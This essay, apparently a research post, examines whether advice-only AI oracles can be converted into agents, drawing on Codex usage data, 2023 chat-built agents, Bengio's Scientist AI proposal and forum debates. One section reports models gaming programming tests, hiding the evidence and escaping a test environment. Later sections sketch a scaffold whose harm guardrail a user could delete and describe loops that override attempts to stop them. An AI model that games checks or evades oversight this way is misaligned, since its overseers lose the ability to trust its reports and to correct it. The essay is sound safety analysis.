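Sales of ready-made agents help show whether people want agents, though they don't measure conversion. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. According to The Next Web, people who aren't developers made up about 20% of Codex's five million weekly users and were adopting it three times faster than engineers. Users were also delegating bigger jobs. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a model estimated would have taken an experienced person eight hours, and by May 2026 the share had risen to 25.6%.

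But uptake was very uneven, as Johnston and colleagues' comparison of Codex with ChatGPT shows:

| Users | Share who used Codex within four weeks | Codex's share of the output from both products |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share for outside organisations had been just above zero in August 2025, so companies took to Codex quickly. The great majority of individuals did not use it more than a year after its release. Some may have used the tools inside ChatGPT, and others may have had no task worth delegating.

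OpenAI's staff had unlimited access to Codex and training in it. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from about 20% to 75% within a month. These people work for the company that makes Codex, so they are a poor guide to everyone else, but their behaviour fits the idea that people hand over more work once doing so is free and easy. Gwern's prediction about demand therefore looks right for businesses but is only weakly supported for private users.

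These figures also suggest that conversion may be dying out, since someone who can rent a capable agent has little reason to spend two days building a worse one with code from a chat assistant.

### From working code to a broken boundary

To get from these cases to a verdict on advice-only AI, one needs roughly the following argument:

1. Users obtained working code for autonomous programs from chat assistants.
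2. Those assistants returned only text.
3. Obtaining and running the code took little time, money or skill.
4. The assistants' providers were trying to prevent this.
5. A more capable advice-only AI would be at least as easy to convert.
6. Therefore, an advice-only restriction does not hold.

Premise 1 is true if it means that some users succeeded. One clear case would be enough, and BabyFoxAGI is probably one. There are very likely many others, since tests of trading code show that current models nearly always produce programs that run. But "working" can only mean that the program acts unattended, not that it does what its owner asked.

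Premise 2 holds for fewer cases than the publicity suggests. It holds for the original BabyAGI, which took no actions, but fails for OpenClaw, which coding agents wrote. Every agent that ran on a model also needed API access, which goes beyond advice.

The evidence for premise 3 is much better. Nakajima needed about 50 prompts over two days, and the swimmer's checker took ten actions. Data from Anthropic's Claude Code sessions suggest that people hardly need a job in software to succeed. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. Verified success means that a model judged that the user achieved their aim and also found firm evidence, such as passing tests. By a looser standard of at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

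Knowing the task mattered more than knowing how to program. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those with at least intermediate knowledge. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Nakajima, an amateur programmer with a clear design, fits this pattern. These figures somewhat overstate how well beginners would do with a plain chat assistant, because the sessions used Claude Code, which can run and repair its own programs.

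Premise 4 is false, at least for the code itself. OpenAI had reviewed applications that ran on its models, but it stopped doing so before the popular agents appeared, and none of its later rules forbade customers from asking for a scaffold. Without this premise, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that an unenforced restriction to text will not stop a willing user from getting an agent. The text-only format therefore gives little protection by itself, and any safety has to come from the people who control the system or decide what to do with its answers.

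Nobody in these cases tested a guarded boundary, and it isn't obvious how well one would work. A provider could tell its assistant to refuse requests for agents, but the swimmer's fixed checker is an ordinary script on a timer, and a user could ask for the parts of the model-driven version in separate conversations. Refusing all such requests would block a lot of normal programming. Guarding the API is easier because every call passes through the provider's own computers, but it can't stop a program that never calls the API.

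Premise 5 is plausible as far as programming skill goes, since better models write better code. But whoever controls a much more powerful system would also have stronger reasons to guard it, and today's assistants don't show whether that guarding would be enough.

### Why there is no success rate

Published cases can show that turning a chat assistant into an agent is easy for some people, but not how often it succeeds, because people are more likely to post about an agent that works than one they abandoned.

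Suppose that 1,000 people try to build an agent and 10% succeed. If builders post about 20% of the successes and 1% of the failures, readers will see 20 successes and 9 failures, an apparent success rate of 69%. In general,

published odds = true odds × (a / b)

where a is the share of successes that people publish and b is the share of failures. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and a/b is 20, which gives published odds of 20 to 9. Nobody knows a/b for chat-built agents, so no number of posts would allow a reader to work back to the true odds.

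The bias may sometimes run the other way. The owner of a profitable trading bot has good reason to keep quiet, while someone who loses a wallet to malicious code, as r_cky0 did, has good reason to warn others. Benchmarks avoid the problem by counting every attempt, but their requests come from researchers. Anthropic's session data include failures by real users, but its researchers could not see whether anyone later used the code.

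### Did tools become agents as predicted?

Gwern's recollection about the API came in a reply to someone who found language models surprisingly lacking in agency and complained that AI risk theorists had not predicted such a gap between intelligence and agency. Gwern answered that the models had plenty of agency. They had learned from text written by people pursuing goals, they produced plans unprompted, and they could usefully control robots without further training. Developers had then given them internet access, plugins and machines to run code on, because this made them more useful. Gwern wrote that all of this had happened "exactly as predicted".

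The other participant accepted that the models would use tools that people gave them, but did not think they had any drive to change the world. In this participant's view, language models respond to a message and then stop, and they have no more drive to escape their restrictions than to do anything else.

These positions are largely compatible. Gwern's examples are mostly of people who wanted agents and built them, which supports the claim about demand. The reply is about whether an AI would steer people towards making it an agent, and nothing in the cases from 2023 contradicts it. Nakajima and Richards both wanted an agent before any model suggested one. "Exactly" is still too strong, because we can predict from economic pressure that people will try to build agents, but not how soon they will build good ones. Auto-GPT, for example, seldom finished a long job. Another participant in the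 discussion thought that its early failures were no reason to expect such agents to fail for long, and later models have confirmed this.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that part of the pressure comes from training, because AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whatever the developers intend. One of their examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests. Users reported that it also hid the evidence in other files. Another is OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to fix a broken test.

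These examples weaken the view that a model merely reacts and then stops. A model trained to finish whole tasks may persist by means nobody wanted, as when some of the builders in Shi and colleagues' tests searched for hidden answers. But in each case people set the task and supplied the tools. The examples don't show a text-only assistant pressing its user to build an agent, so they only indirectly support Armstrong's argument about steering.

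Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that companies make agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. This argument doesn't depend on a theory of drives, and it is consistent with the product dates and the spread of Codex among businesses. It also makes conversion by users less important, since the companies that made the best-known advisers turned them into agents themselves within months and sold them.

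### Is stopping at oracles still a barrier?

Byrnes's 2019 post *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* argued that a world with only oracles would be easier to keep safe than a world with restrained agents, meaning agents designed to ask permission or limit their own impact. A rogue employee, it argued, could easily alter a restrained agent so that it stopped asking, whereas turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would take more work. Byrnes called this extra work "probably not that high a barrier" and thought its height would depend on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking.

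Auto-GPT allows a rough comparison. It was restrained by default, and its owner could remove the restraint just by choosing continuous mode. The owner of a chat assistant first had to obtain a loop, give it tools and connect it to an API. Byrnes was right that turning a chat assistant into an agent takes more work than removing an agent's restraint. But in 2023 the extra work took an enthusiastic amateur about two days, and it takes less now that scaffolds are public.

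The point about access is stronger. Few people would copy endlessly, as the swimmer did, to run a model without an API, so an organisation that stopped other programs from accessing its model would have a real barrier against agents that run on that model. It would have much less protection against fixed programs.

Byrnes also wanted a rule simple enough for outsiders to check, under which the AI may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen". A commenter objected that people who remain technically in the loop may make little difference in practice, and Fall's promise to do whatever GPT-4 said is a good example. Still, it is easy to tell when an AI breaks the rule. OpenAI could count the turns in which ChatGPT did so, which made up at least a fifth of its turns in June 2026.

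The advice-only boundary is useful only if developers commit to it. OpenAI and Anthropic had made no such promise and had commercial reasons to cross it. Byrnes was proposing a rule for far more capable systems. Rival developers would have to agree to the rule, and outsiders would audit compliance. Chat assistants never operated under such an agreement, so we can't tell from their history whether one would have lasted.

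## What does this record leave unknown about superhuman systems?

The people who first worried about oracles had in mind systems better than any human at nearly everything, including programming. GPT-4 was far less capable than that in 2023. Anyone who reasons from BabyAGI to a superhuman oracle assumes that the two are alike in the ways that matter. Some of their differences make the 2023 cases look like stronger evidence than they are. Others mean that a superhuman oracle could be easier to turn into an agent than those cases suggest, or more dangerous once it became one.

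### Whether a program can reach the model

BabyAGI could call GPT-4 three times per task because OpenAI sold access to it through an API. The developer of a superhuman oracle might also sell API access, or might only let people type to it. The 2023 cases are misleading in opposite directions depending on which the developer chooses.

In a comment collected in *All of Ediz Ucar's Comments + Replies*, Ucar imagines a perfect oracle that is not an agent and suggests that "some simple scaffolding" would make a highly agentic system out of it. The first step is to set up API access, so that a program can use the oracle. Ucar was responding to the view that developers who avoid reinforcement learning and similar training probably won't get agents for a long time. David Krueger, an AI researcher, replied that he didn't disagree. Someone else would have an agent even though the careful developer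 did not.

If Ucar is right, the early agents make conversion look less serious than it would be with a superhuman model. Auto-GPT seldom finished a long job, but later tests suggest that this was mostly because the model was too weak. A superhuman model in the same short loop could be a very capable agent, and if the loop suited it badly, the holder could ask the model for a better loop.

If the oracle runs on an isolated machine and people can only type questions and read the answers, the holder can still connect a loop the oracle writes to a rented model, as with the swimmer's checker. The resulting agent would have a superhuman design but an ordinary model. To get an agent as capable as the oracle, the holder would probably have to train a comparable model, which costs vastly more than building a scaffold.

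According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released, and the rest went on experiments, generating data and other research. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the cost of the most expensive single run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

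| Expense | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 building one customer service agent, in Shi and colleagues' tests | $42 |
| The most expensive training run up to July 2026 | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 | $500 million |
| All of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 | $5 billion |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion |

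The last figure, from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, probably includes the cost of serving customers, so it is an upper limit on what Anthropic spent on development in those three months. Even the price of a $100 million training run would pay for about 2.4 million of Opus 5's agents. The estimates for single runs also leave out researchers' pay, which Epoch AI put at 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a model.

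An oracle could reduce this cost by telling its holder what to do. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works from a leading developer could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost, because so much of the spending is on exploration. A superhuman oracle might help even more than a rival's published work. If it had made all the exploration unnecessary, OpenAI's bill for 2024 would have fallen from $5 billion to $500 million, which is still far more than almost anyone can pay. But an oracle might also know a much cheaper way to train a model. If it could explain how to train a model as good as itself for $1 million, isolating it would give little protection against people with $1 million. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, and the 2023 cases provide no evidence about it, because their builders didn't need to train anything.

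The holder could also do without a second model. Each morning, someone could describe the situation to the isolated oracle, copy out a new fixed program, and leave it to act until the next day. This would take a few transfers a day, whereas the swimmer would have needed 48 to run the model-driven checker by hand. The program couldn't consult the oracle when something unexpected happened, so its success would depend on how much the oracle could anticipate. Gemini 2.5 Flash could anticipate enough for simple games with clear rules. How much a superhuman programmer could anticipate in a company or a market is unknown.

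### Designs that people had already thought of

Nakajima designed BabyAGI himself, so GPT-4 didn't give him an idea that people lacked. If someone asked a superhuman oracle for an agent, it might give them a design that no human would have invented.

GPT-4's best designs in Hu and colleagues' experiment beat the human designs it started from, so models can improve on what they are shown. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI designs depart from human ones. For six open-ended machine learning tasks, including classifying photographs, recognising emotions in text and forecasting the weather, they collected 327 published entries by people, with their papers and any available code.

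For each task, the researchers used language models to divide the human methods into modules and list the choices people had made in each. Human experts then corrected the result. Any method can be described as a list of these choices, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ. For example, two forecasting methods that prepare the data and train in the same way but combine their predictions differently have a distance of one. This measure ignores small differences in the code, so two programs that look very different can have a distance of zero.

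Six AI agents attempted each task, once with the human papers and code and once without, making 72 configurations. Each had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions. The agents included Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5.

In 10 of the 72 configurations, the agent matched or beat the best human result. Eight of these were on the emotion task, and on three of the six tasks no agent matched the best human result. Most of the agents' methods were similar to human ones. Of all their methods, 45.3% matched a human method in every module, and another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in one module. Only 3.2% did not fit the modules at all.

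Departing further from human methods rarely improved results. None of the 23 solutions that didn't fit the modules reached the top quarter of results for its task. MLEvolve, the agent that departed furthest, had the worst average rank. The exception was the weather task, where the best solution differed from every human method in at least three modules and beat them all.

The agents don't seem to have looked up the methods they reproduced. When they had the human papers and code, they opened only 5.4% of them, and they searched for existing methods for their task in just 2 of the 60 configurations with internet access. They probably relied on what they had learned in training.

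The study is a limited guide to conversion. The agents it tested designed methods for classification and prediction, not scaffolds for agents. Its measure also uses a loose standard for what counts as human, because the researchers added a new choice to the list if it fitted an existing module. About 4.7% of the choices in methods that fitted the modules were such additions. The agents also had little computing power and ran on models that newer ones have overtaken.

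A superhuman designer can by definition do what people can't, so the habits of weaker designers are poor evidence about it. The 2023 cases, with or without this study, show that an assistant can write down a known design. They probably understate what a superhuman oracle could supply, but they don't prove that an AI can design an agent people couldn't have invented, because that didn't happen in any of them.

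### Code that nobody can check

A programmer can read the original BabyAGI in a few minutes and see what it can and cannot do. A program written by a superhuman oracle might run to millions of lines, or be short but depend on mathematics its reader has never seen. Whoever received it would then be in the position Armstrong described in 2012, choosing a plan based on the AI's account of it.

This might not stop people from running the program. Steinberger ships code he doesn't read, and so does anyone who programs as the swimmer did. But not reading a superhuman system's code could have very different consequences. In one of the worst outcomes among the trading bots, an owner lost everything in a wallet, about $2,500, and found out quickly. If a superhuman design contained a serious fault, or a function that the oracle had deliberately included, its owner might not discover it until it had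 already taken effect. Testing would help only with the situations that somebody thought to test.

Another AI could check the program. *AI Safety* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which an agentic scaffold might propose installing a software patch and a separate predictive model would estimate the consequences. Today's models can miss serious faults, as Wang and colleagues found with trading code. A superhuman reviewer would presumably catch them, but the holder would then have to trust the reviewer, which would be hard for the same reasons that trusting the designer was hard.

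An organisation careful enough to isolate a superhuman system may refuse to run code it can't check, which would make conversion rarer than it was among hobbyists in 2023. So the readable scripts of that year could lead us to overestimate or underestimate how often people would convert such a system. They are more clearly misleading about the danger, because almost everything that could go wrong with BabyAGI was visible in its code.

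### Who wanted the agent

The 2023 cases couldn't have tested Armstrong's argument that a capable planner would recommend being turned into an agent. An assistant trying to become an agent would have given Nakajima the code he asked for, and so would one that was only trying to be helpful.

How much a superhuman system would steer its users may depend on how its developers train it. In a forum discussion, the researcher Matt MacDermott describes a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system rewarded according to something like a company's share price, taking many actions a second over several years. If such a system becomes competent at all, it almost has to be a powerful agent, since it has been selected for pushing the world in a certain direction. At the other end is a system whose outputs are each judged directly, without regard to their effects. MacDermott places the reinforcement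 learning of current language models many steps below the share-price system. It also rewards outcomes, but over shorter series of actions that have less to do with the outside world.

Another participant pointed out that if agency makes a system more capable, a developer who avoids it may need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra computing power could bring some agency back. Nobody in the discussion knew how large this effect would be.

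On MacDermott's view, the assistants of 2023 could be a fair guide to a superhuman system whose training ignored the consequences of its outputs, but they would be dangerously reassuring about one trained to achieve results over months or years. Developers have since moved toward the second kind of training, at least by rewarding models for completing whole tasks.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

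One research programme tries to build a powerful oracle, called Scientist AI, at the safe end of this spectrum. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and twelve co-authors proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories to explain the available data, and another uses these theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. Its developers would train it to explain the world, not to act in it or to please anyone. It could help scientists, check the actions that agents propose, and assist research on safer AI.

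Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They think that ordinary language models pick up human drives by imitating human writing, and that rewarding models for answers people like makes this worse. Their system, the Predictor, would treat most text as a record that somebody said something. If a company's press release states that a new battery lasts a week, the data would contain the statement "the company wrote that the battery lasts a week". The Predictor would have to estimate separately whether the battery does last a week, using everything else it had learned, including what companies tend to write about their batteries.

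The other main requirement is that training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. The Predictor may forecast the effects of publishing a forecast, but no version of it gets selected because its forecasts had good effects. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that training would have no reason to look for this rare pattern. They prove a bound of the form

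probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training has favoured some over others, and C is the most that training could multiply this share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument works only if both are small, and Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements. They also acknowledge that they have specified only a list of requirements for the step that sorts statements from facts.

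If the proposal works, it removes much of the worry about steering. It does not prevent conversion, and its proponents don't claim that it does. The executive summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which they posted on a forum, warns that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do to achieve some goal and continually feeding it the results of each action. In outline, such an agent might look like this:

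```
 1  repeat until GOAL is met:
 2      options = actions that the program could take next
 3      remove each option that the Predictor rates too likely to cause harm
 4      best = the option that the Predictor rates most likely to achieve GOAL
 5      result = carry_out(best)
 6      add best and result to notes
```

The Predictor only supplies probabilities, so something else, such as an ordinary language model, has to suggest the options in line 2. The program as a whole pursues a goal even though the Predictor has none, and a more honest and accurate Predictor would make the program a better agent.

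Line 3 is a simple form of what Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail. In their design, the Predictor estimates how much an action would raise the odds of a specified harm, and the system blocks the action if the increase is above a limit. Giving an answer counts as an action, so the same check applies to it. Someone who runs the program at home could delete line 3. If the developer kept the Predictor on its own computers and released only answers that had passed the check, the user couldn't delete the check but could still try to disguise a harmful plan as a series of innocent questions.

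Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover deliberate misuse, adversarial questions or the safety of agents built on the Predictor, though they expect people to build such agents. Their design puts any agency a system needs into "explicit, auditable scaffolding code" around the Predictor. This idea is attractive as long as people can understand the scaffold, but it would be much less attractive if they asked a superhuman system to write it.

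The executive summary proposes dealing with misuse through technical guardrails, security around the system, and laws, none of which depends on the system being an oracle. So a successful Scientist AI would address Armstrong's argument about steering far better than the claim that a person can get an agent by asking for one.

### One plan or a repeated loop

The commenters under the forum post disagreed about how much work separates an oracle from an agent. One critic argued that an AI that rates chess moves becomes a chess player, with no change to the model, if people call its outputs "moves" instead of "ratings". The same thread contains the view that people could easily make an agent from an oracle by accident, as soon as its answers affect the world in some consistent way. Another commenter went further and wrote that an oracle is an agent if you act on its advice at all.

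MacDermott, one of the paper's co-authors, thought this last claim plainly wrong. A powerful agent is worrying because its outputs bring about a particular outcome even when people try to prevent it. To do this, it has to adjust those outputs to how people will respond. An oracle's answer depends on what is true. If people respond to the answer differently, the outcome changes, and the oracle does nothing to correct for it.

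But mattmacdermott agreed that people could add agency from outside, either by asking the oracle for a plan or by connecting it to the world in a loop that returns the results of its actions. He thought such a loop could in principle produce dangerous agency, as reinforcement learning over long periods can, but that a single plan was "much less worrying". He offered to give his reasons separately, but the thread doesn't contain them.

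One good reason would be that a loop can recover from failure. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each works 90% of the time. If nobody can adjust the plan, it succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If a loop notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time and the plan succeeds about 82% of the time. If the loop treats people's attempts to stop it as failed steps, it overcomes those too. People also can't read all of a loop's steps in advance, as they could with a single plan, because the loop produces each step only after the previous one has happened.

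The person who replied to MacDermott accepted most of this but thought a single plan was "plausibly but not certainly" less worrying. Another commenter gave a better reason for doubt. An oracle's answers would probably be safe if people connected them to the world at random, but many people will use them in very obvious ways, such as asking what code to put in a robot and then putting it in. The commenter wondered whether an oracle trained only to be truthful could still push the world towards some outcome when people used it so directly.

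The cases from 2023 make this doubt more concrete. When someone asks an assistant for an agent, the assistant replies with a single plan, but that plan is a program that contains a loop. The person reads the program at most once, and the loop then runs for as long as the machine is on. So the distinction between a plan and a loop is much less useful if the plan can be software.

A loop that keeps consulting the oracle can still use the oracle's full ability at every step, while a program that the oracle wrote once can later use only its own code and whatever weaker model it calls. MacDermott's ranking therefore seems right for oracles about as good at programming as current assistants. If the oracle were a superhuman programmer, the gap between the two could be much smaller, but the people in the thread had no evidence about how small.

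### How much the 2023 cases should change anyone's mind

A calculation with invented probabilities can show how much weight the cases deserve. Suppose someone who hasn't yet heard about any agents built with chat assistants thinks there is a 50% chance that superhuman oracles are easy to convert. "Easy to convert" means that a person who can only read an oracle's answers could get a highly capable agent from it without much trouble.

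If the claim is true, it would be very surprising if nobody had managed to get a simple agent out of GPT-4, so let the probability of the 2023 cases be 0.95. But the cases were also likely if the claim is false. OpenAI sold access to its models, it had no rule against scaffolds, and people already knew how to design them. None of this would change if superhuman oracles later turned out to be hard to convert because their developers isolated them. So let the probability in that case be 0.80. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the claim is

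(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 0.54

The cases raise the probability from 50% to about 54%. Someone who thinks 0.80 is too high would get 66% by using 0.50 instead. The size of the increase depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which will be close to one for any event that was going to happen anyway.

More cases of the same kind would add little. With the original numbers, passing 90% would take 13 independent observations, each as strong as the first. The famous agents of 2023 are far from independent, since most used the same models in the same few weeks and several of the builders were copying HustleGPT.

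A more informative test would have a different expected result under each of the two possibilities. For example, a developer could take a model stronger than any available to the public, limit access to a page for typing, and have people and software watch for attempts to get an agent's code. One group of volunteers would have a month to use it to obtain an agent that does a job no public model can do. A second group would try the same thing using only public models. If only the first group succeeded, the difference would have come from the guarded model's advice.

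Suppose the volunteers have an 80% chance of succeeding if superhuman oracles are easy to convert and a 20% chance if they aren't. Success would then raise the probability that they are easy to convert from 54% to 83%, and failure would lower it to 23%. The model in the test would still not be superhuman, so the result should probably shift the probability less than this. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the guards remained effective as the models improved.

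That test would not detect steering, because the volunteers would all want an agent already. To detect it, researchers could give an assistant jobs that one answer could complete, such as choosing between two pension plans, and count how often it recommended leaving a program running instead. They would need to compare assistants trained in different ways, because some jobs are better left to a program.
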